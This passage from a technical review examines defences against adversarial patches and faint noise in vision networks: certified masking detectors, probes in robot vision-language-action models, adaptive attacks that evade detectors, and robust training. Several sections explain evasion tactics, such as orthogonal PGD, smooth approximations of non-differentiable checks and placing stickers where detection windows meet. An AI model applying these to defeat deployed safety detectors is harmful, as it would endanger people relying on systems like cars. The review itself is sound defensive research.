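Zhou and colleagues also applied the PatchGuard++ rule to a modern network, masking pixels instead of features. At $\tau = 0.5$, they certified 61.4% of ImageNet images, compared with Xiang and Mittal's 39.0%. Much of the original result's weakness therefore came from the original network, whose small receptive fields limit its accuracy.

A stricter rule raises an alarm whenever any masked prediction disagrees with the ordinary one, whatever its confidence. It still cannot certify an image if some masked prediction is wrong. Suppose the network recognises a lynx, but with one region covered it predicts "cat" with 40% confidence. An attacker could put a patch in that region and try to make every other prediction "cat". If the attacker succeeds, all the predictions agree and the detector raises no alarm.

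Zhou and colleagues' detector, HiCert, closes this gap by also raising an alarm when any masked prediction has a confidence below a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 0.5$, it would raise an alarm for the attacked lynx because one masked prediction has a confidence of 40%. The attacker cannot raise this value because the mask hides the patch. HiCert can therefore certify any image whose wrong masked predictions all have a confidence below $\tau$.

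The table compares the three rules on ImageNet with patches 32 pixels wide. An image counts as certified here only if the network also labels it correctly. The last column adds the clean images that the network mislabels.

| Rule | Certified images | False alarms, correctly labelled images | False alarms, all clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++, $\tau = 0.8$ | 42.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| PatchGuard++, $\tau = 0.5$ | 61.4% | 5.6% | 8.0% |
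| Any disagreement | 69.3% | 16.0% | 24.1% |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.5$ | 77.9% | 25.6% | 34.9% |
| HiCert, $\tau = 0.8$ | 82.0% | 48.6% | 56.6% |

At $\tau = 0.8$, HiCert certifies almost every image that the network labels correctly, but it also raises an alarm for more than half of all clean images. Zhou and colleagues defend this by arguing that safety usually matters more than usefulness in safety-critical systems. That false-alarm rate may be acceptable at a checkpoint where a person can inspect flagged images, but a car processing 20 frames a second would receive about 11 false alarms every second. The PatchGuard++ rule at $\tau = 0.5$ comes closest to the 5% false-alarm rate that Klingner and colleagues allowed, but it leaves more than a third of the images without a guarantee.

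Even when a detector can't certify an image, it might still catch the patches that attackers actually find. Zhou and colleagues tested this by attacking such images with real patches. Under the rule that flags any disagreement, they could defeat the detector on almost every ImageNet image that it had failed to certify because of a wrong masked prediction. On GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, they succeeded on more than a quarter of such images. For ImageNet, at least, the share of images certified seems close to the share actually protected.

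### Networks that tolerate missing regions

All of these methods depend on the network still recognising an image when part of it is hidden. Zhou and colleagues' traffic sign results show how much this ability varies between networks. Their three networks all labelled 97% to 99% of intact GTSRB signs correctly. For patches 16 pixels wide, however, the rule that flags any disagreement certified 82% of images with one network, a masked autoencoder, but only 59% and 43% with the other two. A masked autoencoder first learns by filling in hidden parts of images.

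A network can also learn to tolerate masks later. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports on PatchCleanser, which covers two regions at a time to recover the correct label. With ordinary networks, PatchCleanser certified 1.7% and 4.8% of GTSRB images against patches covering 2.4% of the image. After mask-aware training, it certified 53.5% and 60.0%, while clean accuracy with the defence fell by 0.6 and 2.4 percentage points.

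These figures measure how often the defence recovers the correct label, which is harder than detecting an attack. They come from 2,000 test images and a single training run for each setting. The defence needs 666 runs of the network per image, far too many for live video unless the network is very small.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from the group that developed HiCert, tries to give a guarantee for the image that a system actually receives. It proves that earlier masking methods for recovering the label can never certify an image once a patch has changed its label. Those methods require every masked prediction to match the ordinary one, and the prediction with the patch covered will not match. MRCert allows for the patch that may already be there and for a second, hypothetical one, which means covering up to four regions at once. On ImageNet, its certified accuracy for attacked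 images was 35.1% with patches 16 pixels wide, or about 0.5% of the image.

### Reading a robot's internal activity

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. *Detect and Suppress* (Horiba, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for adversarial patches that uses only the model's internal activity. The model divides its input into pieces called tokens, and every layer computes a list of numbers for each token. The detector is a linear probe, in this case a logistic regression trained on clean and attacked frames. Its input is the average of these lists over all tokens in one layer.

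Horiba and colleagues tested the probe on ten robot tasks, making the patch appear three or ten times per run, for ten frames each time. For the model π0.5, the probe detected 82% of attacked frames when the patch appeared three times, with false alarms on 0.4% of clean frames. With ten appearances, the figures were 85% and 0.7%. Averaging over the whole input therefore doesn't always hide a local attack, as results from Nakka and Salzmann's Mahalanobis detector had already shown.

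In the runs where the patch appeared three times, about 93% of the alarms were correct, but the patch was visible in about 6% of frames, judging from the figures. If only one frame in 10,000 were attacked, as in the earlier example, only about 2% of the alarms would be correct.

The probe also learned to recognise one particular patch. Horiba and colleagues optimised a single patch for each model and used it for both training and testing. In a separate test, the probe detected every frame containing this patch or a patch of random noise, but only 6% of those with a plain white patch and 2% of those with a black one. A probe trained on a patch showing a robot gripper detected every gripper patch but only 20% of the noise patches. The detector seems to respond more to the patch's texture than to the harm it does, so a patch with a different texture could easily go undetected.

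After an alarm, the defence weakens an internal feature associated with the patch. When the patch appeared ten times per run, this raised the share of tasks that π0.5 completed from 26.0% to 32.4%, still far below the 54.4% without an attack. Perfect detection of the patch didn't help further, with a success rate of 29.2%. When the patch stayed in view for the whole run, the defence lowered the success rate from 12.4% to 9.0%. The main difficulty was therefore responding to an alarm rather than detecting the patch.

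### Would these methods catch faint local noise?

SpaNN would probably miss faint noise. If ordinary details produce first-layer values of up to 4, and the noise raises a few of them to 4.2, the maximum barely changes and the noise forms no cluster that stands out. Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN only on visible patches. Arvinte and colleagues had found such patches much easier to detect without false alarms than faint local noise.

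Masking works differently because its proof covers any pixel values the attacker chooses inside the square, including faint noise. If noise of ±4 in a 32-pixel square changed the label of a certified image, PatchGuard++ would have to raise an alarm. This is the strongest reason to think that methods developed for visible patches could also help against faint ones.

The guarantee depends on the size of the altered area. For a square 80 pixels wide, which covers about 13% of the image, the mask from the earlier example would need to be 14 features wide and would hide about a third of all features. Many clean images would then produce disagreements. Nakka and Salzmann's attack on selected rectangles altered about the same share of the image, but its rectangles could be far apart, so no single mask of this size would cover them. Masking offers no protection against noise over the whole image.

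To guarantee detection of two separate patches, the detector has to try pairs of masks, and 289 mask positions give 41,616 pairs. SpaNN does the same computations however many patches there are, but it doesn't guarantee detection.

These certified results are also all for classifiers that give one label per image. A driving network labels every pixel, so a detector would have to compare the label maps outside the masked region. As with crops, masking the noise could undo an indirect attack, but the lost context could also change labels in clean images. The mask could also cover a small pedestrian completely, and the detector could not check the pedestrian's label while it did.

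Internal activity may also reveal faint noise if the detector is trained on suitable examples. Metzen and colleagues' detection network detected perturbations that changed no pixel value by more than 4, although these covered the whole image. If the noise covered only a small region, averaging over all tokens might dilute its effect. A probe could instead score each token separately, much as Nakka and Salzmann scored each location to find mislabelled pixels. It would then need the same correction for multiple tests as a detector that checks many windows.

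## What changes when the attacker knows the detector?

Most of the detection rates so far come from attacks that don't take the detector into account. These rates are a poor guide to how often the detector would catch an adaptive attack, because many different perturbations can usually fool a network, and the detector may miss some of them. Suppose a million perturbations of some strength make a network miss a stop sign, and the detector flags 99.9% of them. An ordinary attack will probably produce one that the detector flags, but an attacker who knows the detector can look for one of the other thousand.

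An attacker who knows the detector can still use the ordinary attack. The detection rate measured against ordinary attacks is therefore an upper limit on the rate against the best adaptive attack, but it does not show how low that rate could fall. Certified detection avoids this problem because its proof covers every attack within the stated class.

### Ten detectors and three levels of knowledge

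Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. The first attacker doesn't know that there is a detector. The second knows how the defender trained the detector but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. The third has full access to the detector.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their developers had reported, even when the attack wasn't designed to evade them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. Their copy of Metzen and colleagues' detection network caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM, but only 81% from the stronger attack, with false alarms on 28% of clean images.

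With full access, Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten detectors. Five made the network no harder to attack, three made it slightly harder, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits. Evading Metzen and colleagues' detector on CIFAR-10 required perturbations 34% larger on average. If the perturbations were measured on pixel values from 0 to 1, their root-mean-square size rose from about 0.8 to 1.0 on the 0–255 scale, which is still very small.

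Keeping the trained detector secret didn't help much either. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy on half the data and attacked that copy. The resulting images also evaded the defender's copy 84% of the time, and making the perturbations 28% larger raised this to 98%. Secrecy might help more in segmentation. Xiao and colleagues found that attacks on one segmentation network barely worked on another, even when the two differed only in their random starting values, though they didn't design these attacks to transfer between networks.

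A failed adaptive attack can also make a detector look more robust than it is. One of the ten detectors randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the output varies. It still caught 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack because they had chosen a poor objective. They got past the detector after changing their approach.

### Orthogonal PGD

An adaptive attack has to make the network err and also keep the detector's score normal. Earlier attacks usually added these two goals together, so they could waste much of the allowed change on improving a score that was already normal while the network's label was still correct. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues, 2021) introduced an attack that avoids this by working on whichever goal it has not yet met and disturbing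 the other as little as possible.

They tried it on four detectors that no one had broken before. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the image a randomly chosen wrong label and the detector raised no alarm. The table shows success rates for the better of two versions of the attack, with the largest change limited to about 2.6 or 8.

| Detector | Earlier best, limit 2.6 | Limit 2.6, 5% false alarms | Limit 2.6, 50% false alarms | Limit 8, 5% false alarms |
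|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 44% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | at most 9% | 93% | 77% | 100% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | 99% | 54% | 100% |

The honeypot detector had an AUROC of 0.994 against FGSM, but the adaptive attack succeeded almost every time. Even when the detectors were set to flag half of all clean images as adversarial, 44% to 93% of the weaker attacks succeeded.

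The steganalysis detector is the most relevant to whole-image noise scores. Like Corbino's detector, it examines differences between neighbouring pixels. It also rounds these differences, which leaves an attacker without a useful gradient. Bryniarski and colleagues replaced the rounding with a smooth approximation and used its gradients to defeat their reimplementation of the detector. A detector without useful gradients is therefore not safe from an attacker who can find a close enough smooth approximation.

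Bryniarski and colleagues also warn against using their attack without adapting it to the defence under test.

### Was the test of the edge detector strong enough?

Klingner and colleagues tested their detector against orthogonal PGD and an attack of their own. Their attack damages both the segmentation and the depth map while rewarding agreement between the edges, and a weight sets the strength of this reward. The table shows detection rates in percent at a false alarm rate of 5%.

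| Attack | KITTI, ε = 4 | KITTI, ε = 8 | Cityscapes, ε = 4 | Cityscapes, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the segmentation | 31 | 71 | 85 | 100 |
| Orthogonal PGD | 26 | 62 | 89 | 100 |
| PGD on both maps | 26 | 74 | 84 | 100 |
| The same, agreement rewarded (weight 0.01) | 28 | 76 | 85 | 99 |
| The same, agreement rewarded (weight 1) | 28 | 77 | 83 | 99 |

They conclude that the detector "cannot be fooled even if the attacker has white box knowledge", meaning full access. In their closing section, they claim only that such an attacker cannot *easily* fool it.

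The KITTI results at ε = 4 are weak support for either version. Ordinary PGD already evades the detector in 69% of these images, so an adaptive attack has little room to improve. There is more room at ε = 8, where orthogonal PGD lowers the detection rate from 71% to 62%. With 200 images, the drop could be chance, but the result does not show that knowledge of the detector is useless. The Cityscapes results are better evidence, because detection was high there and none of the attacks reduced it by much.

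Even those results are only as convincing as the attacks were good at targeting the detector. The detector's score has no useful gradient, so the agreement reward uses the consistency loss from the network's training as a smooth substitute. An attack could improve that loss without improving the detector's score. For orthogonal PGD, Klingner and colleagues don't specify what they used in place of the detector.

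Another reason for doubt is that increasing the weight on agreement a hundredfold, to 1, left the detection rate almost unchanged. The rate should eventually fall towards 5% as the weight increases, although the attack would also do less damage, because an attacker who cared only about avoiding alarms could leave the image alone, and the detector flags about 5% of unaltered images. Either a weight of 1 was still too small to matter, or the attack could not improve the real score by improving the smooth one.

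Another explanation, from Klingner and colleagues, is that damaging the maps conflicts with keeping the edges consistent. Each change to the image also changes the maps it has to match. This is plausible for their attacks, which try to do as much damage as possible. But an attacker may only want to remove one car and leave the rest of the scene intact, as in Nakka and Salzmann's attacks. Most edges would then still match, so the conflict would be much smaller.

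### Random crops against an attacker who expects them

Xiao and colleagues' spatial consistency check compares a network's labels on overlapping random crops. The attacker can't know which crops the detector will choose, so the researchers' adaptive attack draws its own random crops at every step and is optimized to produce the desired labels in those crops as well as in the full image. It uses as many crops per step as the detector uses pairs of crops.

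Across all of Xiao and colleagues' adaptive tests, the AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 1.00, and it never fell below 0.93 with 50 pairs. A simpler detector, which compares the segmentation before and after blurring the image, had an AUROC close to 1 for most ordinary attacks but 0 for some adaptive ones, meaning that every attacked image looked more consistent than every clean one. They could therefore build an effective adaptive attack against at least one detector.

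Their attack on the random crops also had fairly generous limits. It allowed a root-mean-square change of about 15 on the 0–255 scale and ran for about 300 steps, three times the average for the ordinary attack. At 50 crops per step, it used about 15,000 crops in total.

However, one of the targets gave every pixel the same label. If the attack had achieved this in all crops, the labels would have agreed perfectly and the detector would have missed the attack. The near-perfect AUROC shows that the attack didn't achieve this, but not whether it would have with more steps or a better objective. Someone designing a single sticker for a road sign could run far more than 300 steps.

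All the targets also replaced the entire segmentation map, so the attack had to force a specific label on almost every pixel in every crop. This is probably much harder than changing a few labels or causing arbitrary errors, but Xiao and colleagues tested neither of these easier goals. For local changes, an attacker may not even need to know about the detector, since the check did poorly against Nakka and Salzmann's local attacks, which were not designed to evade it.

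### Testing the attack as well as the detector

When an adaptive attack fails, either the detector is robust or the attack is weak. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed the binarization test to help tell the two apart. It modifies the network so that a successful attack certainly exists, then checks whether the evaluator's attack can find one:

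1. Take a clean image and generate many slightly altered copies well inside the allowed range, plus at least one at its edge.
2. Keep the network's internal layers but replace its last layer with a new one that has only two classes.
3. Train the new layer to put the clean image and the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in the other. Skip the image if this doesn't work perfectly.
4. Run the original attack on the new network. Each edge copy is a valid adversarial example, so a strong attack should find one.
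5. Compare the result with random guessing, to make sure that the task was not too easy.

An attack passes Zimmermann and colleagues' test if it succeeds on at least 95% of images. For detectors, they run the test twice. In the regular version, the edge copies must not raise an alarm. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, so in the inverted version the attack must find an image that raises an alarm.

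Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, including three detectors, and 11 of the evaluations failed. One detector's developers had reported that it held up on 99% of attacked images. Their attack targeted only the classifier, and it scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that also targeted the detector. This attack scored 99% on the test, and the detector held up against it on fewer than 12% of images.

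Passing the test doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound, since the two evaluations that passed were also flawed. In one, the developers had used a working attack incorrectly. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. An attack can also fail the test and still break a defence, as happened in four cases.

A version of the test adapted for segmentation networks could settle the doubt about Klingner and colleagues' experiments. An evaluator could plant a perturbation that damages the maps without triggering the detector, then check whether the attack finds it.

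More recently, Vashagh and Razavi-Far reported an AUROC of 0.79 for adaptive attacks on CIFAR-10, but a stronger attack could lower it further.

A designer can also train the detector on images made to evade it, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposes. The training procedure searches for images that the detector misclassifies and corrects the detector on them. No one can compute the strongest attack exactly, so the method approximates it with iterative attacks such as PGD. A detector trained against a weak attack could therefore remain vulnerable to a stronger one.

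### What a robust detector would imply

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) provides a way to judge a claim about a detector without attacking it. A classifier that can either label an image or reject it as adversarial is robust at strength ε on a clean image $x$ if it labels $x$ correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every image within ε of $x$.

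Tramèr showed how to turn this into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. When it receives an image $z$, it does the following:

1. Run the detector. If it accepts $z$, output the label.
2. If it rejects $z$, search all images within ε/2 of $z$ for one that it accepts, and output that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most ε/2 to get $z$. If the detector accepts $z$, the label is correct, because $z$ is within ε of $x$. If it rejects $z$, the search will find something, because the clean image $x$ is itself within ε/2 of $z$ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image $x'$, but

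$$d(x, x') \le d(x, z) + d(z, x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the distance between two images. Since $x'$ is within ε of $x$ and the detector accepts it, its label must be correct too.

This classifier is impractical because no known method can reliably search all the images around $z$ for a large neural network. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit today's robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector that implies a far better classifier than anyone has built is therefore suspect.

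He applied this to 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers much more robust than the best at the time. For example, the results for a detector by Hendrycks and Gimpel on ImageNet at ε = 10 implied a classifier that was right on at least 76% of images at ε = 5, while the best existing one was right on 30%. Most of the 14 had not been tested against adaptive attacks.

Attackers also later broke a detector whose claims were plausible. Its results on CIFAR-10 implied an accuracy of at least 66% at ε = 4, below the 79% that an existing classifier achieved.

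The reduction doesn't show that small perturbations are undetectable. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. This again requires an impractical search, and it also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust. Certified methods come close to this relationship in practice. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4, and a separate, efficient detector reached 37% at ε = 8.

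Robustness at ε, in Tramèr's sense, includes robustness to every smaller perturbation. Klingner and colleagues' detector catches every PGD image at ε = 8 on Cityscapes, but it misses 15% at ε = 4 and 63% at ε = 2. It is therefore not robust at ε = 8 unless the network's maps remain accurate on the images the detector misses.

They plan to make the network withstand weak perturbations and leave all stronger ones to the detector. The proof should also apply to segmentation if "correct" means that the map is accurate enough. If so, a system that handled every adaptive attack up to ε = 32 this way would imply a network that could withstand ε = 16, though only with the impractical search. That is a much stronger claim than detecting ordinary PGD at ε = 32.

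The proof doesn't cover adversarial patches, because patch size is not a distance. If one image differs from a clean image by a small patch on the left, and another differs from it by a small patch on the right, the two images differ from each other by two patches. The step in the proof that adds up the distances therefore fails.

### Knowing where the windows are

An attacker who knows that a detector checks windows could spread the change so that no single window stands out. The 32-window model gives a rough estimate of how much this would help the attacker, though the results are calculated, not experimental. In each row, the attack raises the window scores by a total of 4, and the false alarm rate is 5% per image.

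| Rise in the window scores | Mean detects | Maximum detects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in one window | 17% | 86% |
| 1 in each of four windows | 17% | 14% |
| 0.125 in all 32 windows | 17% | 7% |

Spreading the change removes the advantage of the maximum but doesn't affect the mean, which is another reason to keep the whole-image score.

Against a noise-energy score, the attacker could gain even more. If the effect on the network is proportional to both the size of each change and the number of pixels changed, an attack on four times the area needs changes only a quarter as large. Each window's noise energy then falls to a sixteenth, so the rise of 4 in one window becomes 0.25 in each of four. The mean would catch about 7% of these attacks and the maximum about 6%, barely more than the false alarm rate. An attacker who can only place one sticker can't spread the changes this way.

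The sticker's position matters too. In a fixed grid without overlap, a sticker the size of one window can sit where four windows meet. It then raises each window's score by 1 instead of one window's score by 4, and the maximum's detection rate falls from 86% to 14%. The defender could shift the grid at random for every frame. The attacker could then no longer choose a safe position, and the maximum would detect the sticker in about 34% of frames on average, wherever it was.

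A single window would contain more than 80% of the sticker in about one frame in 12, or about three times in two seconds at 20 frames a second. The defender would have to set the threshold using randomly shifted grids on clean images, and checking many frames would add false alarms.

Randomly shifting the grid would help little against a change spread evenly over the image, because the same faint rise would appear at every grid position. An attacker could also optimise a perturbation over many random grids, as Xiao and colleagues did with crops.

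## Can robust training cover the attacks that detectors miss?

Klingner and colleagues suggest that more robust training could protect the network against weak attacks while the detector catches strong ones, but they left this combination to future work. It can succeed only if the network withstands every attack that is too weak for the detector to catch reliably.

### How adversarial training works

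The most common form of robust training is adversarial training, which uses attacked images as training data. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as one optimisation problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

The inner problem is to find the perturbation $\delta$ that most increases the loss, with no value changing by more than ε. The outer problem is to find the weights $\theta$ that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Training approximately solves the inner problem by running an attack such as PGD on each batch of images, and then adjusts the weights. With ten attack steps, each batch takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

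Developers usually choose a small perturbation strength, ε, because making a network robust lowers its accuracy on clean images. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) builds on the idea that some useful details are also fragile. For example, a faint wing pattern might distinguish two species of bird. If a perturbation of strength ε can erase the pattern, adversarial training teaches the network not to rely on it, even in clean images.

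The table shows accuracy for two classifiers, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on photographs of 200 bird species. Both were trained with a limit of 8 and tested with AutoAttack at several strengths.

| Images and training | Clean | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 93.6% | 37.5% | 5.6% | 0.03% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 83.9% | 80.1% | 76.0% | 66.3% | 45.5% |
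| Birds, ordinary | 76.9% | 0.05% | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Birds, adversarial | 37.4% | 30.8% | 25.0% | 16.0% | 5.7% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training helps a great deal against the weak attacks that detectors tend to miss. On the bird photographs, it halves clean accuracy, and the network still misclassifies most attacked images. Redgrave and Czajka's method leaves the important parts of each training image unperturbed. When people marked those parts, the method raised the same bird network's clean accuracy to 58.3% and its accuracy at ε = 4 to 24.6%, but accuracy at ε = 8 was only 6.7%.

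### How robust are current networks?

In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared ordinarily trained networks with 186 robust classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking, all dating from 2024 or earlier. The last column shows how much clean accuracy the robust classifiers lose on average compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Loss of clean accuracy |
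|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100, ε = 8 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ε = 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The loss on CIFAR-100 falls to 14.0 points when only networks with identical designs are compared. The most robust network on CIFAR-10 reached 75.3% accuracy under attack and 93.6% on clean images. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports further gains on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, again with a modest loss of clean accuracy.

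Whether a network counts as robust at ε = 8 therefore depends on the accuracy required under attack. If the threshold were 90%, none of the CIFAR-10 networks would qualify. None of the ImageNet networks would qualify at ε = 4 either, since even their clean accuracy is below 82%. These networks are also all classifiers, whereas a driving network has to label every pixel and estimate its depth.

### Do the two ranges meet?

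If reliable detection means catching at least 90% of attacks, it starts on KITTI at about ε = 7.5 for FGSM and about 13 to 14 for iterative attacks, based on linear interpolation between the strengths that Klingner and colleagues tested. A network trained against perturbations up to ε = 8 might therefore close the gap for FGSM but leave one from 8 to about 14 for iterative attacks. On Cityscapes, it might leave no gap.

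Even a network that is only partly robust reduces the number of successful attacks. An attack succeeds only if it causes an error and raises no alarm. If the two events are independent, the share of such images is

$$\big(1 - R(\varepsilon)\big)\big(1 - D(\varepsilon)\big)$$

where $R$ is the network's accuracy under attack and $D$ is the detection rate. As a rough illustration, the table combines the CIFAR-10 accuracies above with the detection rates for PGD on KITTI.

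| ε | Errors without an alarm, ordinary network | Errors without an alarm, robust network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 6% | 15% |
| 1 | 59% | 19% |
| 2 | 90% | 23% |
| 4 | 69% | 23% |
| 8 | 29% | 16% |

Robust training removes most of the undetected errors under weak attacks, but more than doubles them on clean images. If attacks are rare, the extra errors on clean images could easily outnumber the errors that robust training prevents.

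The figures come from different tasks, so they don't predict how a real car would perform. Damage and detection are also unlikely to be independent, because the edge detector responds to damage in the network's maps. The most harmful attacks may therefore be easier to catch than assumed in the table.

The two limits may also measure different things. Adversarial training usually limits the largest change, while Klingner and colleagues define strength by the root-mean-square change. An attack that changes a quarter of the values by 16 has a root-mean-square change of 8, but its largest change is twice the limit for a network trained on changes of up to 8.

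Local perturbations make this mismatch worse. In Nakka and Salzmann's attacks on selected rectangles, the largest change was between 26 and 36, which is more than a robustly trained network is trained to resist. The root-mean-square change over the whole image was only 0.6 to 1.2, which is very weak by the detector's measure. An attack like this could fall outside the ranges covered by robust training and the detector, even if those ranges appeared to meet.

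### Training on patches and faint noise together

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, developed a form of adversarial training for object detection models that includes local perturbations. It alters each training image as follows:

1. Give each object a 50% chance of receiving a square patch at a random position inside its box. The side of the square is 28% of the box's diagonal.
2. Divide the square into 64 smaller ones and keep the half where the loss has the largest gradients.
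3. Change the values there by up to 64.
4. Add faint noise of up to 4 over the whole image.

The procedure uses each gradient computation to update both the perturbation and the network's weights, so it needs about as much computation as ordinary training.

Li and colleagues tested whether the model Faster R-CNN could still find people who carried an adversarial patch or wore clothes with an adversarial pattern. They designed the attacks against each defence. The table shows average precision, where a predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least 50%.

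| Defence | Clean | Patch | Clothing texture | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Jedi | 92.3% | 64.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| NAPGuard | 96.1% | 47.0% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Training on faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

PBCAT lowered clean precision by less than one point on these photographs. Jedi and NAPGuard, which are designed to locate the patch, almost completely failed against the clothes, whose patterns cover most of the person. PBCAT did much better even though its training included no such clothes.

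The faint noise was essential. Training with square patches alone gave 35.4% against the patch attack, slightly worse than no defence. Adding the noise raised this to 72.8%, and also choosing the most sensitive parts of each square raised it to 77.6%. But training with faint noise alone doesn't always help. On another model, FCOS, it lowered precision against the patch from 53.9% to 29.9%, while PBCAT raised it to 58.0%.

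Larger training patches did not always give more protection. In a version with 16 sub-patches, doubling the square's side length lowered precision against the patch attack from 78.3% to 63.4%. Li and colleagues suspect that large patches destroy too much of the object for the model to learn from it.

PBCAT also places its strong perturbations inside objects' bounding boxes. Nakka and Salzmann's indirect attacks change the background, where PBCAT's training mostly adds only faint noise. PBCAT's results therefore don't show that it would stop noise on the road from making the detector miss a car.

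### Mixing different attacks

The type of attack used in training matters as well as its strength. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) trained YOLOv3 on images from several whole-image attacks. EBAD makes the model mislabel objects, while OSFD disrupts both the labels and the boxes. CAA also targets the labels, using the relationships between objects in a scene. The table shows mean average precision.

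| Training images | Clean | CAA, ε = 30 | EBAD, ε = 50 | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 75.8% | 17.1% | 28.1% | 8.3% |
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 75.4% | 38.1% | 39.3% | 36.9% |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 68.7% | 66.8% | 66.0% | 49.4% |
| OSFD | 73.5% | 65.1% | 53.5% | 69.1% |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD, ε = 50 | 73.0% | 69.6% | 64.8% | 68.9% |

The mixture kept nearly all of OSFD's protection and gained 11 points against strong EBAD attacks, but lost 2.8 points on clean images. Training on strong EBAD attacks also protected against weak ones, whereas training on weak attacks protected poorly against strong ones. Metzen and colleagues had found the opposite for detectors, which generalised better from weak attacks to strong ones than the reverse. A designer who combines robust training with a detector may therefore need different training attacks for each.

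These results probably overstate the protection against an attacker who adapts to the retrained model. Additional training on clean images alone raised precision on EBAD images at ε = 10 from 22.0% to 48.7%. Winter and colleagues probably made the test images for the original model, since such a large gain would be surprising if they had recomputed the attack for the retrained one. The tests also included no local perturbations.

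### Could people catch the rest?

Human review is a possible fallback when neither defence works, if there is time for it. Redgrave and Czajka asked 330 people to judge whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person saw 50 images, consisting of ten original photographs and four attacked copies of each, at ε = 1, 2, 4 and 8.

Participants almost always missed the faintest perturbations, but they recognised most altered images at ε = 4 and over 80% at ε = 8. The edge detector has trouble with the same faint perturbations. On KITTI, it flags only 5% to 9% of images under iterative attacks at ε = 1 and 2.

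Real reviewers would probably do worse than the participants, who had seen examples of altered images and knew what to look for. Four in five of the images in the test were altered, whereas someone checking ordinary camera footage would rarely see an attack and might stop looking for one.

### Does robust training make attacks easier to detect?

The review *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019) suggests that robust training might help cover these attacks, because a robust network forces the attacker to use larger perturbations. In the earlier noise-energy example, increasing ε from 4 to 8 would raise the detection rate from 20% to 94%. The review left the idea for future work.

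The effect on a detector that relies on damage to the network's maps is less clear. If a robust network's maps stay accurate under a weak attack, their edges will still match and the edge detector will raise fewer alarms. Its detection rate would then fall even though the car would be safer. A fair test should therefore count attacks that cause serious errors without an alarm, and reset the detector's thresholds using the robust network's output on clean images.

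Attacks on a robust network may also look less like noise. *GAT* (2019) compared a classifier built from adversarially trained detectors with an ordinary robust classifier on CIFAR-10. At similar error rates, the images that fooled the detector-based classifier had more visible features of the attacker's target class. If an attack on a driving network drew a faint but recognisable object, the segmentation and depth maps might both include it, and their edges would then agree.

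*A Statistical Defense Approach for Detecting Adversarial Examples* (Cennamo, Freeman and Kummert, 2019) tests a detector with and without adversarial training of the classifier. The detector blurs the image slightly and reduces the number of colour levels, then checks whether the classifier's outputs resemble those for clean images of the predicted class. Without adversarial training, its AUROC was at least 0.95 against DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack, which look for small perturbations. Against FGSM with a limit of about 10, it was only 0.68 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on traffic signs.

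Cennamo and colleagues found that adversarial training improved detection, especially of FGSM. Their detector already caught faint perturbations well and needed help with stronger ones, whereas Klingner and colleagues propose using robust training to cover the faint perturbations that a detector misses. The evidence from Cennamo and colleagues is limited because they used small images, trained only on FGSM, and did not design the attacks to evade the detector.

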